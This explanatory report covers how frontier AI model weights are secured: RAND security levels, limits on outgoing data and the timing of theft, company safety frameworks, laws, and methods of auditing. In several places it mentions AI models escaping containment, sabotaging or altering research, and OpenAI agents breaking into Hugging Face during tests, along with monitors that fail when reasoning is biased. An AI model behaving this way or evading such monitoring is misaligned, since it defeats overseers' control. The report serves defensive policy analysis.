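According to RAND, a company will probably need help from national security agencies to fully implement SL5. The level calls for protection equal to what the US government requires for its most sensitive secrets. Highly reliable experts, such as those agencies, must recommend any hardware the company doesn't develop itself. A company also can't easily prepare for attack methods that only intelligence services know about. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies may need such help at the upper end of SL4 too.

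Gekker and colleagues, who drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, argue that states pose threats no single company can handle. They want governments to share classified intelligence about attackers and help pay for protection that one company couldn't justify commercially. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from the recommendations, as the paper discloses. But the case for sharing intelligence doesn't depend on their judgement, since a company can't buy classified information about a foreign spy agency.

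RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state. If a company's own government might take the weights by legal pressure or force, they would be much harder to protect, and working more closely with that government's agencies could make the problem worse.

The experts disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the measures in SL3 were enough against every attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. If the second group is right, a developer may get little for its money from SL5 protection, though even imperfect protection can make an attack slower, more expensive and easier to notice.

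### The limit on outgoing data

A frontier model is so large that a thief needs time to copy it over a network. The time is easy to work out:

time to copy = size of the weights in bits ÷ bits leaving per second

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte (eight bits) each, is eight trillion bits. A full copy takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) a second and about 93 days at one megabit (a million bits) a second.

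RAND suggests much tighter limits. Under one option at SL3, authorised staff may run their own code on the weights, but the total output per year must stay below about 1% of the size of the weights. SL4 caps the combined output of all outgoing connections from a protected installation at perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year.

But a thief may not need a perfect copy. RAND advises developers setting a limit to assume the weights are at least ten times smaller than they are.

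| Outgoing rate for the example model | Time for a full copy | Time if a tenth of the data is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 5% of the weights a year (about 13,000 bits a second) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the weights a year (about 2,500 bits a second) | 100 years | 10 years |

Even a tenfold allowance may be too small. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that an attack that would once have taken months might take days.

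Limiting the outgoing rate helps mainly by giving defenders more time to notice a theft. If they have a 2% chance each day of spotting a theft in progress, they would catch one that lasts 93 days about 85% of the time, but one that lasts nine days only about 17% of the time. A developer that halves the outgoing rate but stops checking its logs may be less secure than before.

The cap can severely limit a public service. A model that writes 50 tokens a second sends out about 1,600 bits a second, at roughly four characters a token. Under the 5% cap, a data centre that counts as one protected installation could serve only about eight users of the example model at once. Compressing the text would increase that number, but not to the millions that a popular product has. RAND says the right threshold needs more research, and its experts disagreed strongly about whether such limits were useful.

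The critics' case is strong for popular products but much weaker for a model that the developer keeps for its own research. The cap applies only to data leaving the protected area, so thousands of agents can work inside without using any of the allowance. This makes an internal model easier to protect with a cap, provided that staff are willing to take out only small amounts of data.

At SL5, up to 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network. The example model is 1,000 gigabytes, so the limit alone would allow a complete copy to leave in 20 months. The main protection is that several people must review and approve every transfer.

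### The strongest attacker worth stopping

RAND's security levels describe what it takes to stop each kind of attacker, but not which attackers a developer should stop from stealing a given model. The developer can identify the strongest attacker who would plausibly try to steal the model and whose success would be intolerable, then choose the level meant to stop that attacker.

The security level should be high enough to stop the strongest attacker who would try to steal the model and whose success would be intolerable. A rival state might try to steal almost any leading model, but a developer that would lose only money and a few months' lead may decide to tolerate the theft. If the model is dangerous, theft by an amateur would be intolerable, but security that stops only amateurs would be too weak because stronger attackers would also try.

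Suppose a model could help a terrorist group that has one trained biologist rebuild a dangerous virus. Terrorists would plausibly try to get it, perhaps through an employee, so the developer needs at least SL3. SL3 may be enough if the assessor trusts that any state stealing the model would neither use it for weapons nor let it leak. If the state's copy might reach terrorists, the developer should aim for SL4.

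If a model could do most of the work of AI research, its developer should plan for a state trying to steal it. The choice between SL4 and SL5 then depends on how badly that state would want the model. According to RAND, the leading states can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but they give top priority to only a handful. Stealing a model that might determine which country leads in AI could easily be one of those few, so the developer should choose SL5.

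Hendrycks and colleagues would disagree, since they would rely on deterrence against a rival superpower. An assessor who accepts their argument should say so, because it lowers the required security level from SL5 to SL3 or SL4.

The rule can also require SL5, which no company can yet reach. The assessor should still write down SL5. If they write down SL3 because that is what the company can manage, nobody will see how much risk remains when the developer decides whether to train or use the model.

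The chosen level has to apply to every copy of the model. RAND considers five settings where a model may need protection: training, research, internal use, public service and a customer's own premises. If the public service meets SL4 but researchers keep another copy at SL2, a thief will target the researchers' copy.

### What a security level leaves out

Security levels protect the weights against theft, so they only partly address the danger of a model running unsupervised. An isolated network and a cap on outgoing data make it harder to copy the weights out, whether a person or the model itself starts the transfer. At SL4, developers also test the barrier from inside the protected area, using software that tries to copy itself and contact the internet.

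None of this stops a model from misusing access it already has, for example to alter research results. RAND's study does not cover such damage or the misuse of a model through its normal interface.

Thiergart would therefore treat the model itself as a new type of insider threat. She doesn't believe any design could permanently contain an AI far more capable than people, but thinks strong containment could give people time to find better solutions. Gekker and colleagues recommend working out in advance how an AI might attack the systems it runs on. Their experts ranked this among the ten most cost-effective areas for work. For the unsupervised case, even if the Security Level is high, an assessor should ask separately for this analysis and for evidence that people can notice and stop the model.

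The levels also don't cover the ideas behind a model. A researcher can explain an improvement to the training method in a short conversation, and a rival could use it to build a similar model without stealing any weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* sets out a separate five-level scale for such ideas and lists 44 methods of attack. If the danger is that a rival state will speed up its research, the developer needs to choose a level on each scale.

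### The cost to research

SL3 restricts researchers' ability to examine and change a model's weights, which they often want to do. RAND notes that popular software for finding faults in models and for interpretability research, which studies how a model produces its answers, needs full access to the weights and so breaks the SL3 rules. Researchers can still use it on an isolated computer in a guarded room, but this is less convenient and harder to offer to many people.

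Tighter access also hinders safety work. The same tools might help explain why a model oversteps its limits, which an assessor needs to know if the model may run unsupervised. A developer that tightens access should therefore reserve enough places in the isolated room for safety researchers, so that better protection against theft doesn't leave it knowing less about how the model behaves.

The experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argues that better interfaces can ease the conflict, for example by letting researchers send instructions to the model and receive results without being able to read the weights. A limit of one gigabyte of results per researcher each month would be generous for text and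 numbers, but could be too little for work that records everything happening inside a large model.

Restrictions on the company increase sharply at the highest security levels. At SL4, the security team can veto product decisions, and popular machine-learning software would probably fail the security review because it depends on so much outside code. At SL5, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a service that has stopped working. Thiergart says it is still unclear whether a company could run a model for users at all under SL5.

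She also warns against copying government practice. In her informal assessment, a very high share of technical staff at AI companies are not US citizens and can't be replaced, and US security clearances take too long. Dividing information into strict compartments would slow research too much, and few engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. The SL5 Task Force therefore has to find new ways of vetting people, and nobody yet knows whether these will work as well as government clearances.

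A company that thinks only about its lead may reasonably decide that more security isn't worth slower research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is four months ahead of its rivals and that a theft would wipe out the lead. Stricter security would slow its research by 10% and cut the yearly chance of theft from 30% to 10%. The company would lose 1.2 months of progress a year to the slowdown, while the lower chance of theft would save it only 0.8 months on average.

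This calculation leaves out the harm a thief might do with the model. If the model is a possible catastrophic threat, that harm could easily outweigh the missing 0.4 months, but the company would bear only a small part of it. Governments can change the company's calculation by paying for some of the protection or requiring it. Thiergart suggests rewards such as cheaper electricity, or exemptions from building rules, for companies that reach a given security level.

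## What company frameworks and laws require

Most of a developer's obligations to secure a model come from its own frontier safety framework. The main laws require developers to publish such a framework and follow it, but let them choose most of its contents.

### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. It wanted to prepare for dangers that no existing model posed, so it promised to apply stricter safeguards to any model that passed a capability threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic's post explaining the policy's latest rewrite, gives the example of a model that knows enough biology to help make weapons. Such a model would need stronger protection against misuse and theft of its weights.

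A promise like this requires little of a company until a model reaches the threshold, so the company can make it before a valuable product is waiting for release. Anthropic also hoped the promise would lead its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that rivals would copy the idea. Anthropic says both happened, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

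The promise is hard to apply if testers can't tell whether a model has passed the threshold, or if nobody has worked out what the stricter standard requires. The policy also needs to cover the case where the model is ready before the protection is. Anthropic and OpenAI have both run into these problems.

### Security for the weights at each threshold

The three companies' policies are easiest to compare as they stood at the end of 2025, when each still tied a security requirement to a threshold.

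| Dangerous ability | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helping people with modest resources make biological or chemical weapons | ASL-3 | High security controls | About SL2 |
| Hacking | No formal threshold | High security controls, with further safeguards at Critical | About SL2 |
| Speeding up AI research or automating part of it | ASL-3 | High security controls | About SL3 |
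| Automating AI research or speeding it up dramatically | At least ASL-4, which Anthropic left largely undefined | Critical safeguards | About SL4, adopted by the whole field |

The rows are only roughly equivalent because each company words its thresholds differently. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is the easiest to check because it uses RAND's levels directly.

Google DeepMind accepts that a leak of a model with weapons skills could do great damage, but it recommends only about SL2 because it thinks people with few resources are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. However, a terrorist group could get a copy from a dishonest employee, so the model needs at least SL3.

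Google DeepMind raises its recommendation to SL3 for a model that has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress, and to SL4 for one that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI. It reasons that a thief could use such a model to build even stronger ones, which might permanently weaken society's ability to govern the technology. Once models reach the second of these levels, the company wants every leading developer to adopt SL4.

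The chance that a dangerous model is stolen depends on every company that has one. Suppose four companies have equally capable models, and each has a 20% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 59%. If one company cuts its own risk to 5%, that chance falls only to 51%. If all four do so, it falls to 19%.

The argument depends on the models being equally capable. If one company is well ahead, a thief can't get an equivalent model elsewhere, so the company's own security cuts the risk of that capability being stolen, from 20% to 5%. A leading developer therefore has much less reason to wait for the others.

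### Who the ASL-3 standard leaves out

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard and RAND's SL3 have the same number but don't cover the same attackers. SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal groups. Anthropic's standard originally made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In May 2025, the month it put the standard into force for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic widened this exception in version 2.2 of its policy to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders (Anthropic, 2026).

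The standard still covered ordinary employees, but not the ones most likely to succeed at stealing the model. This gap is serious if the main worry is that a terrorist group will get a weapons-capable model through an employee. An assessor who has concluded that a model needs SL3 shouldn't accept ASL-3 as equivalent.

The exception narrows Anthropic's promise, but the company may do more than it promised. Its plans for ASL-3, which it described in October 2024 as non-binding, included several measures that would hinder a dishonest employee. Anyone who wanted access to the weights would have to give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and the access would expire. The company also planned to place fake weights on its systems that would trigger an alarm if opened, and to search its offices for listening devices.

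### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy was to stop if a model was ready before its safeguards were. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable.

Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. The first of Anthropic's three reasons was that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it found that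 "we can't rule it out" persuaded few people.

The second reason was political. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level in the United States. The third reason was that the highest levels might be impossible for one company to reach, and Anthropic gave RAND's SL5 as an example. Anthropic could have written ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

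The new policy separates the measures that Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public, non-binding goals that the company says it will grade itself on. A Risk Report, published every three to six months, describes the dangers of the company's models and the gaps between its actual protections and its recommendations for the industry.

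Under version 3 of Anthropic's policy, a company that misses the recommended level has to explain the gap, whereas the old policy would have required it to stop. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, though any company is free to do that. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

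### Whether the change was justified

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, sees several reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for. He objects that version 3 abandons the commitment to slow down or stop if the company can't show that the risk is under control. He also cites Anthropic's computing deals worth $500 billion and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing costly decisions as evidence to the contrary, including its strict filters against biological weapons and the delay of Mythos.

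*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, is more favourable. It praises the Roadmap and the Risk Reports for their transparency, though both still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It also argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow. Its main concern is that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

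Anthropic's third reason supports dropping the promise only for the highest levels. A promise to stop until SL5 is available could mean stopping for years while rivals continue, and if the rivals' models are equally capable and easy to steal, the pause would do little to keep thieves from getting such a model. But Anthropic says it could introduce ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, so it could have kept the promise for the levels within its reach.

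The ambiguity of the thresholds is a weaker reason for dropping the promise. Ambiguity made it harder to persuade other people, but Anthropic could still protect its own model by applying the stricter standard when it couldn't rule the danger out, as it had already done with Opus 4.

Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic has since delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The company wanted to protect its weights better first, and had raised the security standard it must meet before training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic was evidently willing to slow down without a binding promise, but it also chose when and for how long.

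Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of the Roadmap's goals almost three months early. It built an automated system that finds ways around its filters on biological and chemical weapons, and compared the system's results with those of outsiders it pays to find such weaknesses. The system helps against customers who misuse the model, but not against theft.

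### The later versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.2 gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help choose the company's board. The trust can now ask for an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 brought in the narrower threshold for novel weapons.

The latest of these is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It keeps the structure of version 3, with recommendations for the industry first, then the Roadmap and the Risk Reports. An appendix now contains the AI Safety Levels, once the core of the policy, and the commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists changes to the threshold for automated AI research and to the rules on redactions made since the previous report.

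The policy was still in use that autumn. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy shortly before selling shares to the public. Techkoll's article is a short AI-written summary, so it is weak evidence of what the activation involved.

With so many revisions in a year, an assessor should note which version applied on the day of a decision. A model can fall below a threshold because Anthropic reworded it, even though the model is no less dangerous.

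### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger the company tracks: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical during development, OpenAI must also reduce the risks of developing it, even if it never plans to release the model.

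Critical is therefore the more important threshold for containment. A thief can steal an unfinished model, or the model can escape from a test, so waiting until release is too late. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the leaders.

The 2023 beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was stricter on paper. In it, OpenAI said it would continue developing a model only if the risk was High or lower after it had applied its safeguards. The 2025 version tells the company to halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified them.

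OpenAI had to fill this gap quickly when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, sets out rules that OpenAI had written in the preceding weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The rules require Astra's training and tests to run in the most strictly isolated environments, which OpenAI designed so that breaking into one program would not be enough to reach the internet. Some of the work already met the rules, but a significant amount remained paused until it did.

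OpenAI also requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity for every token it writes, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that examine the model's reasoning and actions. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, and are expected to stop the model if they can't. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

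A response within an hour is quick enough to interrupt an attack that takes all night, but it may be too slow to stop theft, since a thief with a fast connection could copy enough of a large model within minutes. The isolation itself therefore has to prevent copying, without relying on the staff on call.

By November, OpenAI had extended the approach to all its frontier models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains them without live internet access and monitors all internal use that involves tools. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI relies most on isolation during training, when it knows least about how the model behaves.

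OpenAI has not finished turning these practices into rules. In August it promised to revise the *Preparedness Framework* to cover training as well as deployment. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to document its safety argument before continuing any frontier training run that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It described a full safety case, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal.

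### How well the frameworks cover the two dangers

All three companies started with theft and misuse, and their rules for unsupervised operation are newer and less complete.

| Company | Rules on theft | Rules on unsupervised operation | If the protection isn't ready |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Its own security plans, with stricter recommendations for the industry | Risk Reports assess misbehaviour by the model | Explain the gap; a pause is optional |
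| OpenAI | Security controls from High upwards | Monitoring and isolation, much of it added since July 2026 | Halt development at Critical until safeguards are specified |
| Google DeepMind | A recommended RAND level for each threshold | Levels for a model's ability to evade human control, and safety reviews before some large internal deployments | No firm promise; its measures may depend on what others adopt |

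Capability thresholds suit the theft case well. They suit unsupervised operation less well, because they leave out how a model tends to behave.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that in the 2025 version of the framework, only the hacking category triggered safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. A model that was mediocre at hacking but did much of the company's research could have altered results or sabotaged its successors without triggering those safeguards. The monitoring rules of August 2026 partly close this gap, since they apply to the training and testing of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools.

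Google DeepMind's approach comes closer to covering the unsupervised case. A model reaches one of its thresholds when it understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that it might undermine human control if nobody took further precautions. The company's first safeguard is software that monitors the model's written reasoning. This works only while the reasoning is honest, readable and sound, and Mythos 5's reasoning was biased.

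Anthropic's older policy also required a written case for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The case had to identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them. When Anthropic found it hard to rule out that ability in Claude Opus 4.6, it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. It now covers that risk regularly for all its models in its Risk Reports.

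No framework gives a satisfactory answer for a model that needs SL5. OpenAI's rule to halt is the firmest, but OpenAI decides for itself which safeguards are adequate and can end the halt by specifying them. Its framework also lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. Anthropic is more open about the problem but demands less of itself. In practice, a developer whose model needs SL5 will have to decide for itself whether to continue.

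### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. These developers must provide an "adequate level" of cybersecurity, which the Act doesn't define, for the model and for the buildings and machines that hold it.

A code of practice published in July 2025 gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including both insiders and non-state outsiders. They must also protect against a model that copies itself out of their systems or commits sabotage. The code therefore treats the model as a possible insider, which Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did not.

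Under the code, a signatory whose protections aren't ready should continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This rule resembles the promise that Anthropic dropped, though each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to scrutiny by the EU's AI Office.

The code exempts a company from its security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, following the same reasoning as the theft case. An overall comparison could mislead, as it would with Kimi K3, so an assessor should still compare the two models on the most dangerous task.

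The Act is weaker on purely internal models because it mainly applies once a company puts a model on the European market. Under its recitals, a model used only for internal work seems to fall outside the rules if that work isn't essential to a product or service and doesn't affect people's rights. A company that keeps its strongest model for research might therefore avoid some of the duties, even though that model may be the one most worth stealing.

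### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from theft by outsiders or insiders. It must also explain how they manage catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

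The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks of internal use, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report serious incidents, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The reportable incidents cover both dangers, but the law defines them narrowly. Theft of weights counts if it leads to death or injury, so if a foreign state stole a company's weights and no one was hurt, the company would apparently not have to report the theft under this rule.

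SB 53 requires no particular security level. A company that promises SL2 and delivers it has complied, even if the model needs SL4. The fines are also small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company with just enough revenue to fall under the main duties earns in about 18 hours.

The law holds companies to what they publish, which also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a second document for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) says its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code, while its *Preparedness Framework* includes internal practices that go beyond the law. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* also has risk tiers for loss of control and harmful manipulation, which the older *Preparedness Framework* does not track in the same way.

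Calvin complains that Anthropic's version contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the company could break a promise about internal use in its main policy without violating the document it wrote for regulators. An assessor should read both documents but expect the state to enforce only the one written for regulators.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies. Illinois also has a measure, SB 315. The points to check in any state law are whether it covers models before release and whether it sets a minimum level of protection or only makes companies keep their own promises.

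California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The case had only just begun, but it may establish whether a state can penalise a developer for what its models did during internal tests.

### Federal measures

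The main federal measure by December 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September. The companies agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls and to work on common standards, but ignoring the accord does not break the law. OpenAI cites it as one reason for giving four outside organisations access to its unreleased models.

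Two proposals from Anthropic would go further, in different directions. One, a draft federal bill that leaked in the autumn, would replace significant parts of state law. Calvin fears the bill would also make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous model, and thezvi doubts it is clearly better than passing nothing.

Mathur describes a stricter system that Amodei later proposed. Before training a new frontier model or using it internally, companies would have to assess the risks from misbehaviour, poor monitoring and weak security. Government agencies or licensed testers would check the model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or sale. Developers would therefore have to make something close to the full containment judgement, but would no longer have the final decision. This remains a proposal, and Amodei's company has an interest in rules that would also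 bind its rivals.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until their ability to monitor AI has improved. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes to base the limits partly on how well a model predicts text. The measure is called perplexity, and OpenAI tracks its logarithm:

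log-perplexity = − average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A lower score means better predictions. The test uses text held back from training, so the model can't have memorised it. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as the formula assumes, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%. At 0.8 this rises to about 45%, and at 0.7 to about 50%.

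OpenAI has seen new abilities appear during these seemingly small changes. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the scores that Pachocki published.

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
| --- | --- |
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative ability in hacking and mathematics |
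| About 0.76 | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | More new abilities expected, of unknown kinds |

Perplexity is useful for deciding on containment because a developer can measure it while a model is still in training, before testers have worked out how to draw out the model's abilities. If the score is approaching the range in which earlier models became dangerous, the developer can strengthen its security before the model reaches it. Pachocki thinks there is little time, because AI could produce a rush of improvements in training methods as soon as 2027, and he doubts that monitoring will keep up.

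But the score doesn't show which abilities will appear. Pachocki accepts that nobody could easily have used earlier scores to predict the abilities that did appear, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. A low score is a reason to test a model carefully, and it can't replace the tests.

Perplexity also misses most of what happens after the first stage of training. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in between, mainly because the company taught them to reason through problems. A limit based only on perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki says the limits should also use other measurements, which would have to capture much of the progress that perplexity misses.

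Comparing companies is also difficult. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that, according to Microsoft's AI chief, different laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens and scores 0.8 per token, while another splits it into 200 and scores 1.0. Both total 200 for the passage, so they predict it equally well, even though the first has the better (lower) score per token.

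Measuring the score per character would solve that part of the problem, but the score would still depend on the choice of test text, since a model trained on a lot of computer code will do better on code. An independent body would need to keep a secret set of texts and run every company's model on it. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, also worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it, and OpenAI admits that it used little held-out data.

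The proposal sets no first limit and no date. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters noted that the proposal also leaves open exactly which milestone would allow companies to continue and who would check that they had reached it. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the systems that monitor a model's written reasoning. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless welcomed the publication and called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit.

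As it stands, the proposal addresses unsupervised operation much more than theft. Better monitoring could let companies pass the limit while their weights were still at SL2, and a thief would run the stolen model without that monitoring. If developers agree on a limit, they should also attach a security level to it, so that no company trains a model past that point until it can protect the weights.

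## Checking whether the protection is good enough

Once an assessor has written down the security level a model needs, someone has to find out what protection the model has. They should compare the two control by control, and RAND's 262 controls for SL3 are a convenient checklist. If a company says a control exists but offers no evidence, the assessor should treat the control as missing until the company provides some.

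### What to ask for

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of controls | Which attacks the company has prepared for | Whether the controls work and cover every copy |
| Test attacks by outsiders | Whether a skilled team can get in now | Whether a stronger or more patient attacker could |
| Inventory of copies | How many places need protection | Copies that nobody recorded |
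| List of people with access | How many people a thief could bribe or deceive | Whether any of them is dishonest |

A list of controls is the easiest of these to get and to overrate, because a few impressive measures don't make up for gaps elsewhere. Babel's *FT*, a summary of a July 2025 *Financial Times* report, describes how OpenAI had tightened its security. The company kept much of its technology on computers cut off from other networks, required fingerprint scans to enter some rooms, and blocked any internet connection it hadn't specifically approved. RAND lists an isolated network among the measures for SL5, yet assessments reported 17 months later put OpenAI no higher than SL3.

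Test attacks are better evidence, especially when they succeed. A failed attack is weak evidence if the team was inexperienced or had no employee login. Two teams working separately can also give a rough idea of how many flaws remain:

total flaws ≈ flaws found by team A × flaws found by team B ÷ flaws found by both

Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and four of these are found by both. The estimated total is 30, and the teams have found 18 different flaws between them, so about 12 remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones.

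The inventory should include backups, unfinished versions, researchers' copies and copies on rented machines. An assessor can test it by using software to search the company's storage for very large files and comparing the results with the inventory. Even one unlisted copy is a serious finding, because it means the company doesn't know what it has to protect. The list of people should also include administrators who could give themselves access, even if they have never opened the weights.

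### The level OpenAI and Anthropic have reached

The *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 relied on two unnamed people when it put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying on the record that the companies are "not even fully" at SL3. She may have drawn on the same assessments, so her statement isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

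According to Politis' *Financial Times* report, OpenAI replied that protecting its models is a core priority and that it uses several layers of defence, including AI. Anthropic replied that the problem is a matter of national security that companies and governments have to solve together. In the replies as Politis reports them, neither company gives a security level or disputes the rating.

How much the shortfall matters depends on the model. For a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon, protection just below SL3 could be disastrous if the missing controls are those that stop dishonest employees, but unimportant if they concern paperwork. For a model that could do most of the work of AI research, the same protection is at least one level too low, and probably two.

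Rosen told the newspaper that the companies need more help from the US government, including classified assessments of the threats they face. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, thinks the companies could do far more themselves and should be required to. Both can be right, because RAND expects companies to need government help mainly for SL5 and thinks a company can reach SL3 in 6 to 12 months. The need for classified intelligence is therefore a good explanation for falling short of SL5, but not of SL3.

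### What Anthropic says about its own protection

Anthropic has published more about its weight security than most readers would expect, but not enough for outsiders to check it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), an article by a security commentator, summarises the relevant appendix. ASL-3 still does not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders, or by governments that combine previously unknown flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop these attackers.

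This admission fits the December rating, because a company could meet ASL-3 in full and still be just below SL3.

The appendix names ten controls, which fall into four groups.

| Purpose | Controls that Anthropic names |
| --- | --- |
| Make stolen logins useless | Hardware security keys; approved devices only; a new login every hour for powerful cloud accounts; rejection of powerful commands from unapproved locations |
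| Stop an intruder from spreading | Only approved programs may run; separate network sections |
| Restrict people and copies | Two people must approve access to the weights; limits on where cloud storage may be |
| Slow or notice a theft | Limits on outgoing data; central monitoring for unusual activity |

These controls are only a selection. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it counted more than 100. That number can't be compared with RAND's 262, because one company may count five measures separately while another counts them as a single control. An assessor has to match the controls in the two lists by what they do.

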